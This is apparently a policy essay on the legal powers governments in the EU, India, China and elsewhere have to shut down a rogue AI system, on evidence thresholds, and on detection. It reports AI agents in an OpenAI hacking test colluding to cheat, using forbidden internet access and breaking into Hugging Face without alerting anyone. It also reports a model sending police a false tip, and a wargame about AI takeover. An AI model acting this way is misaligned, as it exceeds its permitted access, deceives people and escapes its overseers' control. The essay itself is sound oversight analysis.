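Recalling a product from European customers would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, which came from two models that OpenAI was testing internally. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

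Member states supervise most other AI products, such as hiring software. When a product presents a risk, a national authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. But many governments have been slow to set up their side of the system. Only eight had reportedly told the Commission about their national contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

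National security also remains with the member states, so closing a data center or cutting off a network would depend on national law. In May 2024, France's prime minister blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, during deadly riots. The country's highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful in 2025. It accepted that a prime minister could interrupt such a service in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time and only if no less restrictive measure was immediately available. The government had set no end date and had not made the block conditional on the lack of alternatives.

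### India's rules for suspending networks

India has shut down the internet more often than any other democracy, at considerable cost, and has a detailed procedure for doing so. The government issued the current rules, the Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, in November 2024. They allow the top civil servant in the national home ministry or a state's home department to order a suspension. If that is impossible, a senior official authorized by that civil servant can order one, but the order lapses unless the civil servant confirms it within 24 hours.

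The official can order a suspension only in a public emergency or for public safety, and must consider it "necessary or expedient" for a purpose such as national security or public order. "Expedient" is a weak requirement. Each order can last up to 15 days and must be published with its reasons and the area it covers. Within five days, a committee of three senior officials, none of them a judge, reviews whether the order was lawful.

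The Supreme Court of India had already imposed stricter tests in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020). Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the government's August 2019 communications blackout in Kashmir. The court held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet, so a government that restricts them must pursue a legitimate aim, choose a measure that serves it, consider less intrusive alternatives and keep the harm in proportion to the need. It also ruled that the government must publish its orders so that people can challenge them, and that it cannot suspend the internet indefinitely.

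The ruling set a demanding test for shutdowns but did not itself restore Kashmir's internet. The court told officials to review their own orders, and high-speed mobile service returned to the whole region only many months later, in February 2021.

The 2024 rules cover telecommunications services, so officials could use them to isolate a region where a rogue AI was spreading, but not to suspend a model or close a building. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block websites and apps, as it did with TikTok in 2020. Blocking a foreign chatbot would keep Indian users from reaching it, but it would continue to run abroad.

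### China's network restrictions

Under China's Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, the country's cabinet, can order or approve temporary measures, such as restricting network communications in a particular area, to protect national security and public order or deal with a major security incident. This provision was Article 58 when the law took effect in 2017. It sets no maximum duration or standard of proof and provides for no review. Chinese courts have little room to examine a State Council decision.

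China's 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators make a provider suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Regulators can also have Chinese companies block a foreign service that breaks the rules. The measures apply to services offered to the public, so they mostly would not cover an unreleased model. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but do not create a separate emergency power to shut down an AI system.

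China could probably disconnect networks more easily than the United States could. State-owned companies run its main networks and international connections, so officials would have far fewer private parties to contact.

The table compares the main powers.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Review | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Civil Contingencies Act | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | An actual or approaching emergency, with an urgent need for new rules | 30 days, renewable | Both Houses must approve within seven days; courts | Model, building or network |
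| Britain, Communications Act, section 132 | Secretary of State, through Ofcom | Reasonable grounds to believe it is necessary for public safety, health or national security | None | Company can object afterward; courts | Network; perhaps a building |
| EU, AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | EU courts | Model on the EU market |
| EU, interim measures | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent violation | None stated | EU courts | Model on the EU market |
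| India, 2024 rules | Home ministry or state home department | Public emergency or public safety | 15 days per order | Committee of officials within five days; courts | Network |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | State Council | National security, public order or a major security incident | "Temporary" | None provided | Network |

### What human-rights law requires

International human-rights treaties also limit these powers. The main treaty on speech is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds Britain, India and every EU member state. China has signed but not ratified it. The European Convention on Human Rights has similar rules, which people can enforce in a court in Strasbourg.

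Under both treaties, a restriction on speech must pass three tests:

- **Legality:** a published law must authorize it, clearly enough that people can foresee how officials might use it.
- **Necessity:** it must serve a permitted aim, such as national security or public safety, and no milder measure would do.
- **Proportionality:** the harm it does must not outweigh what it is likely to achieve.

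The Strasbourg court applied these ideas to collateral harm in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A Turkish court wanted to block one website that allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk, Turkey's founder, so the authorities blocked all of Google Sites, which hosted it. A student lost access to his unrelated site as a result. The Strasbourg court found a violation because Turkish law did not clearly allow such a broad block and the Turkish judges had not considered its effect on other users. A government that closed a whole data center to stop one tenant's AI system could face the same objection, especially if the operator could have turned off a single rack.

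As under the First Amendment, suspending a model would be easier to justify than disconnecting a region, which could also stop people from calling an ambulance. A government would have to show that disconnection was likely to work, which would be difficult if copies of the system could keep running inside the region.

In an emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", a government can derogate, which means temporarily suspending some of its treaty obligations. It must notify the other parties to the treaty and may do only what the situation strictly requires. It cannot suspend the right to life, so a derogation would not excuse ignoring an obvious danger to hospital patients.

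Judges tend to give governments more freedom to decide whether an emergency exists than to decide how to respond. After the September 11 attacks, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004, most of Britain's highest judges accepted that there was an emergency but ruled the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009 and added that a state does not have to wait for a disaster before it acts. A government facing a rogue AI could therefore derogate on good evidence of a coming catastrophe, but it would still have to justify each measure.

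### Machines in another country

A government's power to enforce its laws normally ends at its border. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the 1927 *Lotus* case that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. If British officials found a rogue AI in a Brazilian data center, Britain could make it a crime to run the system, but it could not send police to unplug it without Brazil's permission.

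A government that wanted a data center in Brazil shut down could ask Brazil to do it. Brazil belongs to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members keep contact points open around the clock for urgent requests. But the convention is mainly for preserving and sharing evidence, and it does not require a country to turn off a data center on request. India and China are not members.

Pressuring the parent company could be faster, but it works only while the company still controls the machines. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours of a demand from the US government in June. Other governments can threaten fines or loss of access to their markets, but a company may take those threats less seriously than an order from its home government. Britain may want more influence over foreign developers. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*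 that the government has proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

The remaining possibility is to act without the other country's consent, as police have already done on a small scale. In 2019, French police took over a server that controlled a malicious program called Retadup and used it to make the program delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. No government is known to have protested, perhaps because the operation removed unwanted software and left the computers working.

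Countries disagree about when such an operation violates sovereignty, a state's right to control what happens on its own territory. France takes a strict view, under which even breaking into a computer on its territory can be a violation. Britain has argued that there is no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations, and that an operation is unlawful if it coerces another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Many specialists judge an operation by its effects, such as physical damage or equipment that stops working. By that standard, deleting a rogue AI's files might not violate sovereignty, but knocking out the power to the building would.

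International law sometimes excuses a state for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed these excuses in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. One is countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state uses to make another state stop breaking international law. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force. The injured state must usually first demand that the other state comply, though it can skip some steps if the matter is urgent.

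Countermeasures are hard to justify against a rogue AI because they are lawful only against a state that has broken international law, and a government is not normally responsible for a private company's mistake. The case would be stronger if the government knew that the system was attacking other countries from its territory and refused to act, since the International Court of Justice ruled in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other states. But countries dispute how far that duty applies to computers, and a government that learned of the attack only an hour earlier could hardly be said to have refused to act.

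### The plea of necessity

A state can plead necessity under Article 25 of the same articles even if the other state has done nothing wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it helped to cause the danger.

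The classic example of a state acting beyond its borders in an emergency is Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967. The Liberian-registered oil tanker ran aground outside British waters and began leaking oil toward the coast. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

Suppose a rogue AI is running in country B and attacking hospitals in country A, whose engineers have found a way to delete it remotely. Country A could easily show that an essential interest was in grave danger, but it would have more trouble showing that deletion was the only way to protect it. If country B was willing to unplug the machines in time, or if the hospitals could safely disconnect themselves, the plea would fail. The commission's commentary says that a lawful alternative counts even if it is more expensive or less convenient.

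The method would matter too. Deleting the system's files might do little harm to country B, but cutting power to a city would harm an essential interest there. Necessity could not excuse the high-altitude nuclear detonation that Vermeer considered, because it does not excuse an unlawful use of force. A government that wanted to use force would need a different argument, such as self-defense against an armed attack.

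If the AI system had not yet attacked anyone, country A would also have to prove that the danger was imminent. The International Court of Justice considered what counts as imminent in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997), after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project partly because it feared environmental damage. The court said that a danger far in the future could count if it was already certain to happen, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. The commission's commentary sets a somewhat looser standard, accepting some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. A test in which a model behaved deceptively would probably not be enough, but evidence that copies of the model were breaking into power companies might be.

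The rule against contributing to the danger could be a problem for the United States. American companies build many of the most capable models, so American officials may be among the first to learn that one has escaped. If those officials had ignored repeated warnings about the company's safeguards, other countries could argue that the United States had helped to create the emergency. The contribution must be substantial, and merely being the developer's home country should not be enough. Even if its plea succeeded, country A might still have to pay for the damage it caused in country B.

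### Cutting international traffic

A country has much more freedom to cut its own international links. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, governments may stop private communications that appear dangerous to national security or contrary to their laws. Article 35 also lets them suspend international service completely, or only for particular countries or kinds of traffic. They must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's secretary-general.

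A country's right to cut international traffic covers traffic that is only passing through. A country with many undersea cables could therefore disconnect neighbors that had no part in the emergency. The ITU's rules require notification but not permission, and set no penalty for failing to notify. They also require countries to give absolute priority to communications about safety of life, so a government cutting traffic should try to keep emergency calls and air traffic messages working.

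Prompt notification would also help other countries understand a sudden loss of contact with the United States, which could otherwise look like a cyberattack or preparation for war. But an ITU notice goes to nearly 200 governments, so it is a poor way to share secret evidence about a rogue AI or to ask a particular government for urgent help.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the idea before President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments announced the line alongside a regular dialogue on AI's risks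 and benefits, due to meet by November.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". China's version refers to "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, identifies who would answer a call, or commits a government to shut anything down.

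The channel was apparently still unfinished two months later, on November 12, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the two countries as developing it to cover serious incidents involving each other's models. Neither government has announced using the channel.

A working hotline between governments could make several cross-border options easier. If a system escaped from an American company onto Chinese servers, US officials could tell Beijing that the attack was not deliberate and ask it to disconnect the machines. If China agreed, the United States would avoid the legal problems of acting without consent. If China refused, the United States could more easily argue that it had tried the lawful alternatives first.

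Either government might hesitate to call, since a warning could reveal a secret model or a weakness in its defenses. The other government might not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his US counterpart, even though the two militaries had a direct line.

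## How strong should the evidence be before a shutdown is ordered?

Few of the laws that could support a shutdown order specify how sure an official must be that the danger is real. The right standard of evidence depends on the measure and can vary widely, as a short calculation shows.

### Reasonable grounds, preponderance and clear and convincing proof

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence the law requires before someone may treat a claim as true. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is one of the weaker standards. British ministers must meet it to restrict a network under the Communications Act 2003, and Amendment NC12 would apply it to data centers. An official must point to facts that could lead a sensible person to believe the claim, but need not show that the claim is probably true. In *Mugesera v. Canada* (2005), an immigration case, Canada's Supreme Court placed the same phrase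 above mere suspicion and below the ordinary civil standard.

The ordinary standard is a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard. Courts give no official figure for it, but lawyers often think of it as about a 75 percent likelihood. Criminal courts go further and require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which officials could hardly gather in an emergency.

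In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. In a lawsuit over money, a wrong verdict is about equally bad for either party, so the preponderance standard splits the risk roughly evenly. Frank Addington, however, faced indefinite commitment to a mental hospital. The justices thought a wrongful commitment could harm him much more than a wrongful release could harm the state, so they required clear and convincing evidence. They did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists can seldom be that certain that someone will be dangerous.

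The same reasoning supports a low standard for suspending an AI model and a higher one for cutting a region's power, where a mistake could also kill people. AI experts would be forecasting what a system might do, as psychiatrists do with a patient, so a very demanding standard could block badly needed orders.

A law can set one standard for facts and another for forecasts. Officials might need clear and convincing evidence that a model has copied itself to outside machines, but only have to show a 10 percent chance that the copies will attack the power grid. NC12 comes close to this by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that catastrophe is reasonably likely. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no standard for either.

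### How closely judges would check the evidence

Judges who review an official's decision usually check only whether the official had some evidence and gave a sensible explanation, and they tend to be more lenient when national security is involved. Two rulings on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show how much the results can vary.

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that she owed the government deference on national security but ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page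 memorandum, which an official had written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

The main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. Lin wrote that the company "could have readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had asked. She also found no urgency that excused them from hearing the company first. An official considering a shutdown could similarly misunderstand how a model works, and even a one-hour call with the developer might prevent that.

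A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's action under the other statute. They found "ample support" for it, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, quotes the majority as saying it owed the military "more deference" on "assessments of national security".

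The majority also held that the government did not have to prove bad intent. Judge Henderson dissented on that point, arguing that Congress had meant the statute for deliberate subversion. If courts applied the majority's approach to other security laws, shutdown orders would be easier to defend, because officials could seldom prove what an AI system intended.

In April, the appeals court had refused Anthropic's request to pause the Pentagon's decision during the lawsuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. A developer who asked a court to pause a shutdown order might lose for similar reasons. But both rulings concern what the government buys and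 from whom, which officials have a lot of freedom to decide. A shutdown order would stop a company from serving anyone, so judges might examine the evidence more closely. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Courts have deferred even more to some findings by the President. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered President Trump's claim that he needed the National Guard to enforce the law in Los Angeles. They decided to accept such a finding if it was "a colorable assessment of the facts and law", meaning a plausible one, within a "range of honest judgment". Eleven other judges of that court objected that this was far too much deference, because Congress had allowed the deployment only under specific conditions.

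Even that lenient test has limits. Just Security describes lower courts that gave Trump significant deference but still found, at least preliminarily, that his account of conditions in other cities fell outside the range the test allows. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused by 6 to 3 to let him start deploying troops in Chicago. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025), the justices thought the law he cited probably did not permit the deployment. They were interpreting the statute rather than doubting his view of the danger. Two months later, in the tariff case *Learning Resources*, three justices wrote that even emergency statutes must clearly authorize decisions of great economic and political importance.

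A court would therefore be more likely to strike down a shutdown order because no law allowed it than because the danger wasn't real. If Congress clearly authorized shutdowns, officials could probably act on thin evidence with little risk that a judge would overrule them. If Congress wanted to require strong evidence, it would have to write that requirement into the law.

### When an order is worth its cost

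Officials can estimate a sensible threshold from four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *L* is the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts.
- *s* is the share of that loss the order would avert.
- *C* is the collateral cost of the order, which people pay whether or not the danger is real.

Without an order, the expected loss is *pL*. With an order, people pay *C* for certain, and if the danger is real they also suffer the part of the loss that the order fails to avert. The expected loss is then *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. The order is worth giving when

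*C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *s*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *psL*. Dividing by *sL* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*sL*)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Order | Collateral cost (*C*) | Loss without an order (*L*) | Share averted (*s*) | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shutdown that reaches most copies | $30 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 6% |
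| Broad shutdown that misses most copies | $30 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1 | 30% |
| Model suspension | $0.3 billion | $1 trillion | 0.3 | 0.1% |

In the top row, the shutdown costs $30 billion and would avert $500 billion of damage if the danger was real, so it is worth ordering if the probability of danger is above 6 percent. In the middle row, the cost and the danger are the same but the shutdown averts only a fifth as much damage, so the probability must be five times as high, or 30 percent. A shutdown that averted less than 3 percent of the loss would not be worth ordering even if everyone was certain of the danger. The global measures that Vermeer studied have this problem, because they would cost a great deal and might avert very little.

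The 6 percent threshold compares a broad shutdown with doing nothing, but officials could often suspend the model instead. The broad shutdown costs $29.7 billion more than the suspension and averts another fifth of the loss, or $200 billion if the danger is real, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above about 15 percent. Between 0.1 and 15 percent, officials should suspend only the model. Having a cheaper alternative raises the probability needed to justify a broad shutdown, which is a good reason to build precise controls before an emergency.

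The ordinary civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, sets the threshold at 50 percent. Under the formula, that threshold is right only when a false alarm and a missed alarm cost the same. In the top row of the table, a false alarm costs $30 billion, while a missed alarm costs $470 billion (the $500 billion of avoidable damage minus the $30 billion cost of the order). The missed alarm costs almost 16 times as much, so a law that required the civil standard would block many orders worth giving.

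### What an alarm proves

An alarm from a very accurate detector can still be wrong most of the time if real dangers are rare. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 cases a detector examines involves a real danger. The detector catches 99 percent of the real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless cases. (These figures are invented too, and may be much better than what real monitoring achieves.)

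Suppose a detector screens 10 million cases, of which 1,000 are dangerous. It catches 990 of the dangerous cases but also gives about 10,000 false alarms, because there are so many harmless cases. Only 990 of the roughly 11,000 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 9 percent chance of danger. People often guess a number close to 99 percent, because they think about the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the danger is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

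Suppose a second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first, checks every alarm. It would confirm about 980 of the 990 real dangers but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both detectors raised an alarm, the chance of real danger would be about 99 percent. With the invented costs above, officials should suspend the model after one alarm and order a broad shutdown only after the second detector confirms it.

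That jump from 9 to 99 percent depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes would often be related. Both might read the same logs, which an AI system could have altered. Two monitoring models might share training data and therefore the same blind spots. Both might mistake a harmless security exercise for an attack. If the second detector repeated one in ten of the first detector's false alarms, it would confirm about 1,000 of them along with the 980 real dangers, so a confirmed alarm would be real only about half the time.

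People can also mistake one report for several. Nearly all US intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological-weapons labs before the 2003 invasion came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. In June 2026, at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior US officials about Anthropic's models. Their calls added a lot of evidence if they had run their own tests, but little if they were repeating what Amazon had found. An official in that position should ask each company how it got its information.

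The probability of danger before the alarm matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If 1 case in 100 were dangerous instead of 1 in 10,000, the same single alarm would mean about a 91 percent chance of danger. California's lawsuit cites more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, which suggests that loss of control may not be very rare, but none of them caused close to $1 trillion in damage. Officials must therefore estimate how often loss of control leads to disaster, and they can't get that estimate from a detector that only detects loss of control.

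### Waiting a day, or suspending for a day

Officials can also wait for better evidence, which helps if that evidence could change their decision. But in the meantime the system may spread and the damage may grow. In the formula, *s* falls with time because a later order averts less of the loss.

Suppose officials have received one alarm, the chance of danger is 9 percent, and investigators can determine within a day whether the danger is real. A broad shutdown would avert 50 percent of the loss if ordered today but only 30 percent if ordered tomorrow. Officials could also suspend the model for the day, which would slow the spread enough for a broad shutdown tomorrow to avert 45 percent. The table uses the same invented costs as before, including the full $0.3 billion for the suspension, even if it lasts only a day.

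| Choice | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.09 × 1,000 | $90 billion |
| Order a broad shutdown now | 30 + 0.09 × 500 | $75 billion |
| Wait a day, then shut down if the danger is real | 0.09 × (30 + 700) | $65.7 billion |
| Suspend the model and take no further action | 0.3 + 0.09 × 700 | $63.3 billion |
| Suspend for a day, then shut down if the danger is real | 0.3 + 0.09 × (30 + 550) | $52.5 billion |

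Waiting is better than an immediate shutdown here because there is a 91 percent chance that officials will learn they don't need one, which saves $30 billion. The short suspension is better still because officials get the same information while limiting the damage.

The ranking changes if the danger is more likely or moves faster. With these figures, an immediate broad shutdown becomes the best choice once *p* rises above about 37 percent, because officials then have less to learn and more to lose by delaying. An immediate shutdown would also be better than simply waiting if the system spread so fast that a shutdown tomorrow would prevent less than about 20 percent of the loss. The suspension would be nearly worthless if the dangerous copies were running on machines the developer did not control.

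US law accepts weaker evidence for shorter measures in other fields. Indefinite commitment to a mental hospital requires clear and convincing evidence, but *Competence to Stand Trial*, a commentary in a psychiatry journal, notes that Washington State's highest court accepted a preponderance of the evidence for a 14-day commitment. A shutdown law could similarly allow a three-day suspension on reasonable grounds, but require a preponderance of the evidence to extend it and clear and convincing evidence for a broad shutdown lasting weeks. With the invented figures above, the two higher standards would be too strict, so lawmakers should choose them only if they expect broad orders to cost much more or be much less effective.

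The procurement statute in the D.C. Circuit case is another model. It requires an agency head to state in writing that the action is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". In an urgent case, the agency can act before notifying the company but must let it respond as soon as practicable afterward. A shutdown law that followed the same sequence would let officials act within minutes and still give the developer an early chance to correct a misunderstanding.

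A short order can become a long one if officials keep renewing it. After three days, investigators might still be unable to rule out hidden copies of the AI system, and an official who had already taken the blame for the disruption might see little reason to risk lifting the order. Requiring stronger evidence for each extension would prevent the official from renewing the order just by repeating the original warning.

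### Objections to the calculation

Nobody knows *p* or *L* accurately, so the 6 percent threshold is only a rough figure. Officials can still use it, because they only need to know whether the probability is clearly above the threshold, clearly below it or too close to call. If the possible loss were $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the threshold for suspending the model would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, and a single alarm at 9 percent would still justify it. The threshold for the broad shutdown would rise from 6 to 60 percent. A tenfold error would therefore undermine the case for the broad shutdown but not for the suspension, so officials should treat the more expensive order with more suspicion.

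Officials who refuse to use numbers still judge them implicitly. Someone who thinks there is a 9 percent chance of danger and rejects a shutdown costing $30 billion is in effect judging that it would prevent less than about $333 billion in harm if the danger is real. Stating that figure lets other people challenge it.

A harder problem is that an extreme loss can outweigh every other consideration. If someone values the loss from human extinction at $10 quadrillion, the threshold for the broad shutdown falls to a probability of six in a million. Almost any rumor would then justify turning off a country's data centers. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price.

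A broad shutdown carries extreme risks too. If one country suddenly disconnected itself, a nuclear-armed rival might think that a war was starting. If the order had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as large as the one it was meant to prevent, and would avert half the loss, it would be justified only if the original catastrophe was more than 0.2 percent likely, however large *L* was. The systems most capable of causing extinction would probably also be the hardest to stop, so *s* could be very small in these cases. Officials could also refuse to act on a huge hypothetical loss unless they had specific evidence about a particular system. That rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it would prevent people from getting a shutdown ordered just by telling a frightening story.

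People who favor shutdowns often appeal to precaution, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of this principle gives no guidance, because precautions create dangers too. A safety researcher could use it to argue for disconnecting the region, and a hospital director could use it to argue against. The formula avoids this contradiction by counting the harm from both acting and not acting. Sunstein did support special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials also consider the harm the precautions might cause. His argument supports a short model suspension much better than a long regional disconnection, because officials can reverse the suspension before it does much harm.

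The calculation also assumes that officials are honest. A threshold of 0.1 percent is so low that an official could use it to suspend almost any company's model, including a political critic's. Judge Lin's finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should respect real security expertise without accepting a pretext. Raising the threshold would make abuse harder, but it would also block orders that would address real dangers with little disruption. It would be better to keep the threshold low and require written reasons, a technical assessment from someone outside the political leadership, a short time limit and quick review by a judge.

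Finally, officials may care more about blame than about total harm. In 1976, the director of the US Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, pushed for mass vaccination against a swine flu that he feared would become a pandemic. The pandemic never came, some vaccinated people developed a paralyzing illness, and Sencer lost his job. Officials can also be blamed for the opposite mistake. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances people had received beforehand. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014.

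Fear of blame could distort a shutdown decision in either direction. The harm from a shutdown would be visible immediately, while nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented, so an official might wait too long. After one widely publicized missed alarm, the next official might shut down systems at every warning. Governments could reduce both pressures by agreeing on evidence thresholds in advance and having the official record the evidence and estimated costs when making the decision. Investigators could then judge the decision by what the official knew at the time, even if it turned out badly.

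## Could officials know in time that an AI system is out of control?

An evidence threshold helps only if officials get the evidence while a shutdown order could still help. In the best-documented cases of 2026, they would have gotten it too late. OpenAI took about nine days to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police a false murder tip in July, and Anthropic didn't tell them until October.

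Officials also need to establish whether a state, a criminal, a fault or an AI system caused an attack or failure, a step known as attribution.

### RAND's simulated attack

RAND tested how senior officials might respond to an emergency without knowing who or what caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security.

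In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so misidentifying the culprit could have ruled out the response that was needed.

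Because the players didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they favored more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. But in every run they doubted that the government could shut down so many systems at once. They asked which systems were riskiest, how to switch off only those, and what the side effects would be.

They also looked for steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Officials might therefore be ready to order a narrow shutdown before they knew the cause. But they might lack the legal authority, since sanctions law requires a foreign threat and the President's power over wire communications requires at least a threat of war.

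In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had acted on their own, had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories. All four groups now wanted to cooperate with China and attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems the government would need to coordinate its response.

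The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Only 7 of the 50 participants were current or former senior decision-makers, and 33 were analysts. The organizers also gave the players a correct attribution after a week, which real officials might not get.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, and agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages about how to cheat. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, written by two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research. They count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

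About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards turned off for the test. Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff saw several warnings before the attack.

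| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has gained administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
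| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A new alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
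| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had evidence of trouble nearly seven weeks before the break-in, but its staff treated each event as a problem with a test or with software. According to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

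Hugging Face caught the attack with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Government investigators could run into the same problem unless they had a suitable model ready.

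Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement, so officials could have known by July 16 that an AI system had carried out a serious attack. But an official who wanted to order a suspension that week would not have known which model to suspend or which company to call. RAND's players were in a similar position in the first turn.

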